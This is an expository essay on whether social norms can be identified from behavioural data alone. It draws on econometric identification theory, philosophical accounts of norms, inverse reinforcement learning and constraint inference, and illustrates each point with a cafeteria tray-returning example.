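# Can social norms be identified from behaviour alone?

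## Norms, preferences, beliefs and what it means to identify them

Social norms are the informal rules of conduct that hold in a group, and people use them to explain behaviour as varied as queueing and child marriage. Suppose a diner in a cafeteria finishes lunch and carries her tray to a rack at the far end of the room. She may like a tidy room. She may believe that the management fines people who leave trays on the tables. Or she may be following a norm, returning her tray because the other diners return theirs and think everyone should. Someone who only sees her carry the tray to the rack can't tell which explanation is right. It is less clear whether a longer and more detailed record of behaviour would help, and what it would have to contain. Econometricians, who estimate economic models from data, have worked on problems of this form for about a century, and their terms can be applied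 to norms with little change.

### Identification and observational equivalence

An analyst with an endless record of behaviour would know the full distribution of the data, meaning how often each possible observation occurs. A quantity is *identified* if that distribution, together with the stated assumptions, leaves only one possible value for it. Two explanations are *observationally equivalent* if they imply the same distribution, in which case no amount of that data can show which is right.

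Assuming an endless record sets aside the separate problem of sampling error. With forty diners, the observed return rate may be far from the true one by chance, and watching more diners would fix that. Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, separated this problem from identification by splitting inference into two steps. The analyst first infers the distribution that produced a finite sample, then infers the behaviour behind that distribution. More observations help only with the first step.

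In Koopmans's example, an economist observes the price P and the quantity sold Q in a market over many periods, and wants to know the demand and supply curves. Suppose, for illustration, that true demand is Q = 10 − P + u and true supply is Q = 1 + P + v, where u and v are random shifts that nobody observes. Each observed pair of P and Q is a point where the two lines cross, so it satisfies both equations and any weighted average of them. Koopmans imagines a prankster who adds two thirds of the demand equation to one third of the supply equation. Here that gives Q = 7 − P/3 + (2u + v)/3, which the prankster announces as the demand curve. It slopes downwards, as a demand curve should, and it fits the data exactly as well as the true one does, however many observations the economist collects.

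A further variable can help distinguish the demand curve from mixtures of demand and supply, given an assumption about that variable. Suppose the good is a crop whose supply depends on rainfall, and assume that rainfall has no direct effect on demand and no connection with the unobserved shifts. Any mixture containing some of the supply equation would then include rainfall, which the assumption excludes from the demand curve. The data now identify demand, though still not supply, and only if rainfall really does affect supply. Econometricians use the term *exclusion restriction* for an assumption that a variable affects behaviour only through one named cause.

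Koopmans and Reiersol (1950), in *The Identification of Structural Characteristics*, gave the general definition of equivalence and tied identification to a model, meaning the whole set of explanations the analyst is willing to consider. If the analyst widens the set, a quantity that had only one possible value may have several. An analyst can always achieve identification by ruling out rival explanations in advance, and may be tempted to. Koopmans and Reiersol argued that assumptions should come from prior knowledge of the subject, and perhaps from a concern for simplicity, but not from the wish to identify whatever the researcher happens to be interested in.

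What can be identified also depends on the type of data. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018), a survey of more than two dozen uses of the term "identification", starts from what an analyst could learn from unlimited amounts of the kind of data at hand. For example, counts of returned trays both with and without a fine in force may identify things that a plain count would leave open, however long the record. Data that don't determine a single value for a quantity may still narrow it to a range, which econometricians call set identification.

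### Preferences and beliefs

In Cristina Bicchieri's influential account of norms, to prefer A to B is to be disposed to choose A over B, all things considered ("Diagnosing Norms", in *Norms in the Wild*, 2016). This differs from the everyday sense of preferring as liking, since someone who loves chocolate ice cream but is allergic to it prefers vanilla by Bicchieri's definition. On this usage the diner prefers to return her tray whatever her reason, so calling it a preference explains little about why she does it. It matters more whether the preference is *conditional*, meaning that it depends on what other people do or approve of. From here on, "preference" or "taste" without an adjective means an unconditional ranking of outcomes or actions.

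An unconditional preference can be unselfish. A diner who returns her tray to spare the cleaners some work cares about other people, but she would do the same even if nobody else did and nobody thought she should. Economists call this kind of taste a social preference, and Bicchieri and Sontuoso (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Accounts of Social Norms*, warn against confusing it with a social norm. A social preference is a fairly stable disposition towards some principle, whereas norm-following changes with what people in a particular group expect of each other.

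Several kinds of belief are involved. The belief that the management fines people is a factual belief. An *empirical expectation* is a belief about what others do, for instance that most diners return their trays. A *normative expectation* is a belief about what others think one ought to do. It can differ from the believer's own opinion, since a diner may find the tray rule silly and still be sure that everybody around her takes it seriously.

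### Norms as conditional preferences

Bicchieri defines a social norm as a rule that people prefer to follow if they believe both that most people in their reference network follow it and that most people in that network think they ought to. The reference network is the people who matter to the choice. For the diner, that probably means colleagues at nearby tables rather than customers of a cafeteria across town.

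A norm in this sense is partly made of beliefs and preferences, so the question "is it a norm or a preference?" has to be restated as "is the preference conditional or unconditional?" The answer depends on what the diner would do if the others stopped returning their trays, or stopped caring. The question "is it a norm or a belief?" also needs restating, because a diner who follows a norm and a diner who fears a fine both act on beliefs. The difference is whether those beliefs are about the other diners or about the management. Disapproving looks from the next table count as part of the norm, since groups commonly enforce norms through informal sanctions of that sort.

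Habits, conventions and descriptive regularities are easy to mistake for social norms. A *habit* is something a person keeps doing because it meets her own needs, whatever anyone else does, like opening an umbrella in the rain. A *convention*, such as driving on the left, solves a coordination problem in which each person wants to match the others and nobody gains by deviating alone. A *descriptive regularity* is what most people in a group do, for whatever reason. Bicchieri notes that a shared custom and a practice that depends on expectations may look identical to an observer, and that the same practice can be a custom in one population and a social norm in another.

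Bicchieri is even more pessimistic about prohibitions. If nobody in the cafeteria ever sits down at a stranger's table, a norm may forbid it, or nobody may want to. *The Grammar of Society* (2006) holds that in most such cases we cannot tell which without assessing people's beliefs and expectations. One of her own examples weakens this conclusion, though. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported that the Ik, a starving group of hunter-gatherers, mended leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and create a debt, and hunted alone so as not to have to share the catch. Nobody was complying with the norm of reciprocity, but their efforts to avoid it were also behaviour, and are hard to explain if no such norm existed. A record of who does what, when, and in whose sight may therefore contain evidence of a norm even where a count of compliant acts would show none.

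### Norms as shared attitudes

Geoffrey Brennan, Lina Eriksson, Robert Goodin and Nicholas Southwood define norms without reference to preferences. According to Gaus's (2014) review of their book *Explaining Norms*, they hold that a principle is a norm in a group if and only if a significant proportion of the members have normative attitudes corresponding to it, and a significant proportion know that a significant proportion have these attitudes. Normative attitudes include judging that an act is wrong and being disposed to disapprove of people who do it. On this view, the function of norms is to make people accountable to one another.

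Two thought experiments are central to the argument. In *Norms and Conventions*, Southwood and Eriksson (2011) describe friends who meet for lunch every Friday at Imelda's Inn. Each wants to come if the others come, and expects them to. But they all loathe obligations, and would stop enjoying the lunches if anyone felt obliged to come. So there is a regularity, with expectations and conditional desires, but no norm. The second case is set in an imagined Moldova, where people judge it wrong to urinate in public swimming pools, disapprove of anyone who does, and know that their neighbours feel the same, but do it anyway. Southwood and Eriksson consider this a norm without compliance.

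Bicchieri can agree about Imelda's Inn, because the friends have no normative expectations. The Moldovan case is harder for her. Her definition requires people to believe that others comply, whether or not they do, and in Gaus's telling the Moldovans wrongly believe this. But if to prefer something is to be disposed to choose it, people who hold both expectations and still break the rule don't seem to have the conditional preference she requires, in which case there is no norm by her definition.

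Gaus doubts that such cases should decide anything. He thinks a definition meant for explanation is justified by generating hypotheses that the data support, and that Bicchieri's has done so even if it misses some ways in which English speakers use the word "norm". Henderson (2014), also reviewing the book, is more sympathetic to normative attitudes but questions a third case, the Philanthropians, who judge that everyone must give half their income to the poor and disapprove of those who don't, yet supposedly do not care what others do with their money. Henderson finds it hard to make sense of disapproval that doesn't rest on a preference. If he is right, the two accounts will pick out the same norms more often than the thought experiments suggest.

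The dispute matters for identification mainly because it changes what an analyst needs to learn. On Bicchieri's account, that is how choices depend on expectations. On the account of Brennan and his co-authors, it is what people judge and what they know about each other's judgments, and reactions are better evidence of these than compliance, which is weak evidence of either. Southwood and Eriksson borrow here from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who observed that chess players all move the queen in the same way, which any outsider could record, but also treat the move as a standard. The players show this by criticising anyone who breaks it and accepting such criticism themselves.

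Dietrich and Spiekermann (2025) argue in *What Are Social Norms?* that a process of communication creates a norm, and that attitudes and practices are typical effects of the norm. For example, neighbours nod when one of them says that people here keep the noise down after ten, or passengers tut at someone blocking the left side of a London escalator. If they are right, a sufficiently full record of behaviour would include the acts that create the norm. The analyst would still have to interpret those acts, since a tut may express support for a rule or only annoyance at being late.

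### What counts as behavioural data

*Behavioural data* are records of what agents do and in what circumstances, including how they react to others, but not their reports of what they think. In the cafeteria, these data include whether each diner returns the tray, how far away the rack is, whether a sign threatens a fine and who else is in the room. They also include reactions when someone leaves a tray behind, such as a glare, a complaint or a neighbour clearing it away. A questionnaire answer such as "I think people should return their trays" is a report, so it is not behavioural data.

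Scolding is a borderline case, because a diner who tells another to take the tray back is both acting and voicing an opinion. This report counts the rebuke as behaviour because it is something one person did to another, and excluding it would remove much of what Hart had in mind. Treating it as sincere testimony about the speaker's beliefs requires a separate assumption.

### A model of the cafeteria

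A small model makes the tray example exact (psychologists have used the same scene in a study of how people infer norms). Suppose a diner gains or loses the following by returning her tray, all measured in the same units:

- t, her taste for returning it;
- c, the cost of the walk to the rack;
- kq, where k is her sensitivity to the norm and q is the share of diners who, she believes, think people ought to return their trays;
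- pF, where p is the chance of a fine, as she sees it, if she leaves the tray, and F is the size of the fine.

Her net gain is t − c + kq + pF, plus a random disturbance for everything else that varies from lunch to lunch, such as a phone call or a heavy bag. She returns the tray if the total is above zero. If the disturbance follows a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped and centred on zero, then the probability R that she returns the tray satisfies

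log[R / (1 − R)] = t − c + kq + pF.

The left-hand side is the log-odds of returning the tray, which is the logarithm of the chance that she returns it divided by the chance that she doesn't.

Bicchieri and Sontuoso had already used the letter k in a utility function where a player's material payoff falls by k times the largest loss that a breach of the norm causes to any other player. A later version applies the norm term only if the player believes that everyone else will follow some rule. The cafeteria model has no such condition, so it leaves out empirical expectations. This omission doesn't affect the comparison as long as the populations see equally many trays come back, as the three below do.

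We set the effort of the walk at c = 1. Without taste, norm or fine, the log-odds of returning a tray are −1, so about 27% of diners return theirs. The next three populations each have a single motive.

| Population | Only motive present | Log-odds | Return rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste | t = 2 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 73% |
| Norm | k = 2.5, q = 0.8 | 2.5 × 0.8 − 1 = 1 | 73% |
| Fine | p = 0.2, F = 10 | 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1 | 73% |

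Log-odds of 1 mean odds of about 2.718 to 1, which give a return rate of 2.718/3.718, or about 0.731, in all three populations. If the diners within each population are alike and choose independently of one another, this rate determines the whole distribution of the data, so the populations are observationally equivalent. A larger sample would not distinguish them, because it would only estimate the same 73% more precisely. The standard error of the observed rate is about 4.4 percentage points with 100 diners and under half a point with 10,000.

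Mixed motives fit just as well. Any values for which t + kq + pF = 2 give the same rate, so with the cost known the data identify the sum but none of its parts. Basse and Bojinov (2020) note in *A general theory of identification* that statisticians usually require the mapping from parameters to data distributions to be one-to-one, which it is not here. If none of the three terms can be negative, the rate still restricts taste to between 0 and 2. Richer data could identify more, since changing the fine or the diners' beliefs about each other would change one term and leave the others the same.

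The two accounts of norms also disagree about cases in the model. Suppose that 80% of diners in the taste population think people ought to return their trays, and everyone knows it. Then q is 0.8, but k is zero, so the return rate stays at 73% and nobody's choice depends on what the others think. Brennan and his co-authors would say that this cafeteria has a norm, though the norm isn't why people return their trays, while Bicchieri would say that it has none. If q instead falls to zero in the norm population while k stays at 2.5, the return rate drops to 27%. Yet Bicchieri allows that a norm may exist even when people don't follow it because their expectations are not met. On either account, a low return rate therefore doesn't prove that the norm is absent.

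An analyst could infer a norm from the original 73% return rate by assuming that nobody has a taste for tidiness and nobody fears a fine. The rate then implies kq = 2. The arithmetic is correct, but it points to a norm only because the two assumptions rule out the other explanations, and no return rate, however precisely measured, could be evidence against those assumptions.

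## What one agent's choices reveal about its rewards and constraints

A single return rate could not distinguish the effects of a taste, a norm and a fine. Now suppose the analyst can watch one diner at every lunch, forever, and knows that the diner understands her circumstances and chooses well given her aims. Better conditions for inferring motives from behaviour would be hard to find. (Agents whose rationality is unknown raise further problems, discussed later.) The theory of this case comes from an older branch of econometrics and from *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), which infers the reward function an agent pursues from its observed actions.

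### The softmax choice rule

IRL usually models the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. This has a set of *states*, a set of *actions*, *transition probabilities* for each next state given the current state and action, and a *reward function* r(s, a), which is the payoff from taking action a in state s. A *discount factor* γ, at least 0 and below 1, is the weight on a payoff one step later relative to the same payoff now. The agent's *policy* π(a | s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s.

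Suppose the diner eats at the same table every day and nobody else uses it. The table is tidy at the next lunch if she returns her tray and messy if she leaves it. There are two states, tidy and messy, and two actions, return and leave. With γ = 0.5, a reward at the next lunch counts half as much to her as the same reward today.

An action is worth its immediate reward plus whatever it leads to. Its *action value* is

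Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)],

where V(s′) is the value of being in the next state s′ and E averages over the possible next states.

If the diner always took the action with the highest value, her choices would show only which action that was. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that almost nothing then follows about her reward. A constant reward, for example, makes every action optimal and so fits any behaviour at all. Most of the theory therefore assumes some noise. Under the *softmax* rule, the agent takes better actions more often but takes every action sometimes:

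π(a | s) = exp[Q(s, a) − V(s)], with V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, b),

where the sum runs over all the available actions b. With two actions and no future, this is the logistic rule of the cafeteria model. The noise helps the analyst, because the frequency of the worse actions shows how much worse they are.

If every state keeps recurring, an endless record of an agent's behaviour gives its policy and the transition probabilities exactly, but not the discount factor γ or the amount of noise in its choices. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) treats γ as known, because identifying it from choices takes further assumptions or information. It also fixes the amount of noise, since doubling the noise and all the rewards together would leave behaviour the same. Rewards are therefore measured relative to the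 noise in the agent's own choices, and comparing them with another agent's rewards assumes that both agents are equally noisy.

### The same model in econometrics

Econometricians had their own model of such agents, *dynamic discrete choice*, which John Rust used in 1987 to study when to replace bus engines. Its agent always takes the best action, but each action's payoff includes a random shock that the agent sees and the analyst doesn't, such as having a heavy bag that day. *Entropy-regularised* IRL has no shocks. Its agent randomises on purpose because it receives a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices over the actions.

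*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that the model with shocks and the model with an entropy bonus are equivalent when the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, with mean zero. For the agent with shocks, the probability that action a is best is then the softmax probability, and the expected value of the best action is log Σ exp Q(s, b). The agent with the entropy bonus chooses the probabilities that maximise its average action value plus entropy. These are also the softmax probabilities, and the maximum is also log Σ exp Q(s, b). Both agents therefore satisfy the same equations for Q and V. Those equations have only one solution, so the same reward produces the same policy and the same distribution of data in both models.

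So no record of states and actions can show whether the diner responds to unseen shocks or deliberately randomises. This is harmless here because the reward function is the same either way, so identification results from one field hold in the other. But the equivalence leaves open what the reward represents. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of models of how people travel, use the same equivalence but warn that it does not make utility, reward and constraints behaviourally interchangeable. A flexible reward can absorb other influences on choice, such as the fact that an option was never available to the traveller.

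### Potential shaping

Taking logarithms of the softmax rule and subtracting gives, for any two actions a and b in the same state,

log π(a | s) − log π(b | s) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, b).

Choices therefore reveal only the differences between action values within a state. Cao and colleagues use a counting argument to show how much this leaves undetermined. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The action probabilities in each state sum to one, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, n too few. For the diner, there are four rewards to find from two return rates.

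The missing n numbers correspond to a transformation called *potential shaping*, which Andrew Ng and colleagues described in 1999. Choose any function Φ(s), the potential, and replace the reward by

r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s′)].

Suppose that this raises the value of every state s by Φ(s). The new action value is then

r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s′)] + γE[V(s′) + Φ(s′)] = Q(s, a) + Φ(s).

Every action in state s gains the same amount, so the softmax probabilities don't change. The logarithm of the sum also rises by Φ(s), as supposed. Adding up the extra terms along a path gives the same result. The agent receives Φ(s₀) − γΦ(s₁) at the first step, γΦ(s₁) − γ²Φ(s₂) at the second, and so on. Everything cancels except Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started and so cannot affect its choices.

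For given transitions and a given γ, two reward functions produce the same policy if and only if they differ by potential shaping. Kang credits this result to Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar, who proved it for dynamic discrete choice in 2002, and to Cao and colleagues, who gave the version for entropy-regularised agents. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends identification results of this kind to general state and action spaces and shows that two standard ways of fitting a reward are equivalent given unlimited data, so the ambiguity doesn't come from having finitely many states or from a poor choice of algorithm.

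The ambiguity can hide a difference that matters for norms. Suppose the diner returns her tray at 73% of lunches, whether her table is tidy or messy. One analyst thinks returning a tray is worth 1 to her and leaving it is worth nothing. Another thinks she doesn't care about either act, but sitting at a tidy table is worth 2 to her.

| State and action | Reward for the act | Reward for a tidy table | Difference |
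|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy, return | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| Tidy, leave | 0 | 2 | +2 |
| Messy, return | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Messy, leave | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the first reward, returning the tray is worth 1 more than leaving it, whatever the state of the table. Under the second, returning it makes the next table tidy, which is worth 2 at the next lunch and so 0.5 × 2 = 1 today. The log-odds of returning are 1 in both cases, which gives a 73% probability of returning the tray. The last column is the shaping term for Φ(tidy) = 2 and Φ(messy) = 0. Diners with these two rewards will always behave identically in this environment, even though the first might be following a rule about trays and the second wants a clean place to eat.

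### Anchor actions

The usual remedy in econometrics is to declare the reward of one action in each state known in advance, most often as zero. This is the *anchor-action* assumption. Writing a* for the anchor, the softmax rule gives V(s) = Q(s, a*) − log π(a* | s), and if the anchor's reward is zero then Q(s, a*) is just γE[V(s′)]. Hence

V(s) = γE[V(s′)] − log π(a* | s),

with the next state drawn as if the agent had taken the anchor action. This is one equation per state, and only V is unknown. Once the analyst has solved for V, the action values follow from the observed choice probabilities, and the rewards follow from the action values.

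Suppose the analyst sets the reward for leaving the tray to zero. The diner leaves it 27% of the time, and −log 0.269 is about 1.31. Leaving always leads to a messy table, so V(messy) = 0.5 × V(messy) + 1.31, which gives V(messy) = 2.63, and V(tidy) is the same. The reward for returning is then log 0.731 + 2.63 − 0.5 × 2.63, or 1, so the analyst has recovered the reward for the act. But if the analyst sets the reward for returning to zero instead, they find from the same data that leaving has a reward of −1, which looks more like a penalty.

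Machine learning researchers have often made a different assumption, that rewards depend only on the state. Kang shows that adversarial IRL, a 2017 method that tries to separate reward from potential, can recover the reward only under this assumption and several others, including deterministic transitions. For the diner, the state-only assumption leaves one possible reward (up to an added constant), which is 2 for a tidy table. It also rules out from the start any norm about what people do rather than how things turn out. Two reasonable assumptions therefore lead to different motives, both of which fit the diner's record perfectly.

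Kang calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction, because it doesn't limit the behaviour that the model can represent. That is fair if the aim is to predict or compare behaviour in the same environment. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) shows when the normalisation matters. With transitions and γ fixed, any reward that fits the policy, including the logarithm of the observed policy, gives the right differences in value between policies. The normalisation matters for predicting behaviour under new transitions or a new γ, and for interpreting the reward, which is what someone looking for a norm is doing.

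For norms, then, an anchor is a substantive claim. If the reward for leaving a tray combines the diner's taste for leaving it with the force of a norm against doing so, an analyst who sets that reward to zero assumes in advance that the two sum to zero in every state. Rust anchored the reward for replacing a bus engine, and a bus company can look up what a new engine costs. There is no comparable record of the discomfort of leaving a tray. More general normalisations fix the average reward over several actions instead of the reward of one, and an analyst can sometimes set that average from outside data, such as recorded medical outcomes. In the cafeteria, the outside data would have to measure tastes or norms directly.

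### Watching the agent in a second environment

A better remedy is to change the diner's circumstances. Suppose the staff start clearing her table every evening, so that it is tidy at the next lunch whatever she does. She still returns her tray 73% of the time if she values the act, but the rate falls to 50% if she values a tidy table, because she no longer has any reason to return it.

Cao and colleagues prove a general version. If two agents have the same reward function but different transition probabilities or discount factors, their two policies together identify the reward up to an added constant, as long as the environments differ enough. Changing only the discount factor γ can be enough. Raising the diner's weight on the next lunch from 0.5 to 0.9 would increase her return rate to 86% under a reward for a tidy table, but leave it at 73% under a reward for the act. *Identifiability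 and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also singles out the case of two experts who act in one environment with different discount factors. The analyst would have to know both discount factors, which are hard to infer from choices, and be sure that the reward had stayed the same.

Identification also requires that the environments differ enough. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains this in terms of shaping. Identification fails if a potential in the first environment can change the reward function in the same way as another potential in the second. Suppose that the staff clear the diner's table on one evening in three, and that she gives the next lunch a weight of 0.75. Leaving her tray now results in an untidy table only two times in three, but she gives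 the next day more weight than before. The two changes cancel, since 0.75 × ⅔ × 2 = 1, so both explanations again predict 73%.

Adding more tasks doesn't help if each task has its own reward. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recovers rewards for many tasks at once, and identifies each reward by assuming it satisfies a known normalisation.

### Taste minus penalty

Suppose that the analyst has found two environments that differ enough and has even settled the constant, so that the reward function is known exactly. There is still a problem that is specific to norms. If a norm works as a penalty C(s, a) on certain actions, and t(s, a) is the agent's taste for them, then

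r(s, a) = t(s, a) − C(s, a).

The equations for Q, V and π depend on the taste and the penalty only through the difference between them. Adding the same amount to both doesn't change the reward, so it doesn't change behaviour under any transitions or discount factor.

For example, suppose returning the tray is worth 0 and leaving it is worth −1. The diner may dislike leaving it, with a taste of −1 and no penalty, or she may like being spared the walk, with a taste of 1, and face a penalty of 2. These are the taste and norm populations of the cafeteria model. Both versions of her will always behave identically, whether or not the staff clear her table and whether or not she cares about tomorrow. Potential shaping changes the reward function, so a second environment can reveal a difference that doesn't show in the first. Splitting the reward differently into taste and penalty leaves the reward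 function unchanged, so her behaviour under new transitions can't reveal which split is correct.

To separate the two, the analyst needs something that moves the penalty and leaves the taste fixed. In the cafeteria model the penalty is kq, so a change in the diner's normative expectation q would do this. If q falls from 0.8 to zero and her log-odds of returning fall from 1 to −1, the penalty has fallen by 2. This inference rests on an exclusion restriction of the same kind as the one about rainfall in the crop market, namely that q affects her behaviour only through the norm. It also identifies just the change in the penalty. To get the whole penalty, and with it the taste, the analyst must know some circumstance in which the penalty is zero. (Penalties that depend on what other people have just done are more complicated still.)

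### Norms as constraints

People often describe a norm as ruling an option out, rather than making it less attractive as a penalty would. Computer scientists can model this with a *constrained* Markov decision process, in which the agent maximises its reward subject to limits. A *hard* constraint forbids certain states or actions altogether, while a *soft* one, in the usual formulation, caps their expected total over time. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) describes *inverse constraint learning*, or constraint inference, as the analogue of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) that aims to learn the constraints an expert implicitly satisfies.

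The field is applied mainly to robotics and driving, but social norms do come up. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of drivers who settle on an unwritten speed limit and a minimum gap to the next car, partly because of social norms. To drive as people do, a self-driving car would have to infer these limits from watching human drivers.

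An agent's constraints can be inferred by looking for things it would have done if it could. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, start from the known cost function of a task and generate trajectories that would have cost the expert less than the one it chose. If the expert is competent, each of these trajectories must break a constraint somewhere. Another common method tests candidate constraints by computing how probable the observed trajectories are under each one, for an agent with a given reward. If the agent never takes a rewarding shortcut, forbidding it makes the observed trajectories more probable, because the model no longer assigns probability to trips along the shortcut.

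Both methods require a known reward because, as Liu and colleagues explain, different combinations of rewards and constraints can account for the same demonstrations. Algorithms therefore generally assume that rewards are observable and look for the smallest set of constraints that best explains the data. Recent papers still make this assumption. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) learns a constraint from several tasks, each with a known reward, and *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) also uses observable rewards.

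Constraint inference assumes that the reward is known. An engineer who built the task may well know it, but in the cafeteria the result depends on what the analyst assumes people want. If nobody ever sits down at a stranger's table, the method would infer a constraint, but only because the analyst had already assumed that people wanted to sit down.

### Shadow prices

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how constraints on an agent affect reward identification. Their simplest example has one state and two actions, with rewards of 0 and 2. Without a constraint, a softmax agent would take the second action 88% of the time. A constraint caps that share at 75%, so the agent takes the second action exactly 75% of the time.

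The log-odds of 75% are log 3, or about 1.10. An agent with no constraint and a reward of only 1.10 for the second action would behave the same way. The gap, 2 − 1.10 = 0.90, is the constraint's *shadow price*, the rate at which the agent would gain if the cap were slightly looser. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, as long as the limits leave some room for choice, an entropy-regularised agent with constraints behaves in any one environment exactly like an unconstrained agent whose reward includes the shadow price as a penalty.

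An active constraint, meaning one that the agent pushes up against, makes more rewards compatible with the agent's behaviour than potential shaping alone does. An analyst who is sure that there is no cap concludes that the second action is worth 1.10 more than the first, but one who knows about the cap can conclude only that it is worth at least 1.10 more, because an agent with a stronger desire would stop at the same limit. Allowing for a possible constraint therefore turns exact identification into set identification.

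Restricting the reward to a few known features can make it identifiable again. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's condition is roughly that no combination of the features can also be built from shaping terms and the constraints' cost functions. This condition fails for the diner at her own table. If the feature is a tidy table and the constraint is on leaving trays, shaping terms and the cost function for leaving trays add up to exactly a reward for a tidy table.

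### Raising the gain from violation

A constraint and a penalty can produce the same behaviour in one environment, but they produce different behaviour when the stakes change. Suppose the second action is taking the window table, and a turn-taking norm limits each diner to taking it at three lunches in four. The table below compares a diner under this cap with one who has no cap but feels a fixed penalty of 0.90 whenever she takes the window table. The analyst varies how much better the window table is, for instance by opening or closing the blinds.

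| Gain from the window table | Share of lunches there, with the cap | Share of lunches there, with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 52% |
| 2 | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 75% | 89% |
| 4 | 75% | 96% |

The diners behave alike only when the gain is 2. As the gain rises, the penalised diner gives in more and more often, while the capped diner stays at 75% because the shadow price of her constraint rises too. If the analyst ignores the constraint and fits a penalty instead, that penalty will therefore be right for only one level of gain, and its predictions will fail at others. The test requires the analyst to know that the gain has risen, but not its initial value.

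A softmax agent with finite rewards has some chance of taking any action, so no finite penalty can rule an action out completely, as a hard constraint does. An infinite record of the agent's choices would therefore distinguish a hard constraint from any finite penalty, but in a record of a thousand lunches, a large enough penalty would look the same as a constraint.

The slope of the line shows how rigid the behaviour is, but not whether it comes from a norm or a taste. Many norms allow exceptions. A diner who runs out to take an emergency call leaves her tray behind, and the people at the next table would think it odd if she didn't. Bicchieri's definition doesn't require people to follow a norm in all circumstances, and in the cafeteria model the norm is a finite term that a long enough walk can outweigh. Some tastes, on the other hand, are completely rigid. A diner with a severe peanut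 allergy won't eat the satay however cheap it gets, even if she is the only customer.

Rigid behaviour can also come from outside the agent. If the cafeteria's booking system gave each diner the window table for at most three lunches in four, the capped column would look the same. The window-table test reveals something about the form of whatever restrains her, which helps predict what she will do when the stakes rise. But changing the gain doesn't show whether the restraint comes from other people's expectations.

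### Constraints shared by agents with unknown rewards

A few researchers have tried to drop the assumption of known rewards by using several tasks or agents that share a constraint. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, consider drivers who have different destinations and driving styles but obey the same limits. They prove that there may be no single penalty that all the drivers share, even if the rewards are known. The example of the window table suggests why. A diner who gains 2 from the table and one who gains 3 both stop at 75%, but the first behaves as if the penalty were 0.90 and the second as if it were 1.90.

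Their own method avoids estimating rewards or penalties. If every demonstrated behaviour respects the limits, and the limits apply to expected totals, then any mixture of those behaviours respects them too. The method permits all such mixtures and nothing else. The demonstrations can't justify permitting more, because for any behaviour outside this set, some rewards and constraints fit all the demonstrations and forbid it. This caution is sensible for a self-driving car, but the method would be far too strict as a description of a group's norms, because it treats everything that nobody has tried as possibly forbidden.

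Finding constraints is fundamentally harder when rewards are completely unknown, because any policy that gives every action some probability is optimal for an unconstrained agent whose reward is the logarithm of that policy. If the analyst allows each agent its own reward, of any form, such behaviour can always be explained without a constraint. A method can therefore find constraints only if it restricts the rewards agents may have.

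Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, separate rewards from constraints by assuming that rewards depend only on the type of terrain. They simulated a grid of grass, rock, water and ordinary tiles, in which agents travel from one corner to the opposite corner and can't enter the water. Half of the agents prefer grass and half prefer rock. The algorithm received ten trajectories from each kind of agent, shuffled and unlabelled. It sorted them into groups, estimated each group's preferences, and searched for tiles that, if forbidden, would make both groups' trajectories more probable.

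The algorithm correctly marked the water as forbidden, but it also marked several tiles that were open to everyone, because neither type of agent had gone there. Shah and colleagues attribute these errors to the limited coverage of the data, and more varied agents would presumably remove some of them. But the errors are of the same kind as Bicchieri's problem with prohibitions, since the algorithm treated tiles that agents had no reason to visit as forbidden.

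The search also makes the opposite error, missing real constraints, because it covers only tiles that no agent has visited. That is reasonable for water that the agents physically can't enter, but people do break norms. The search would exclude a norm that diners follow at 73% of lunches.

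## When the agent's rationality is unknown

The results so far have used the softmax rule, or something like it, to connect what the diner wants with what she does. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey the econometric and machine learning literatures and note that both assume people are rational, meaning they maximise expected reward. Real people forget things, misjudge risks and plan less far ahead than they should. If the diner leaves her tray on the table, she may not care about trays, or she may have meant to return it and got distracted.

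### Planners and rewards

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) divides an agent into a reward function R and a *planner* p. The reward function is what the agent wants. The planner turns any reward function into a policy, so it contains all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. Examples of planners include the softmax rule and always choosing the worst available action.

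The observer knows the environment and the agent's complete policy π, meaning what she would do in every situation, but knows neither p nor R. The observer can already predict everything the agent will do, and so would learn nothing more by watching her for longer. A pair (p, R) is *compatible* with the policy if p(R) = π.

In this model, every reward function is compatible with every policy. For any reward function R and policy π, let p be the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π.

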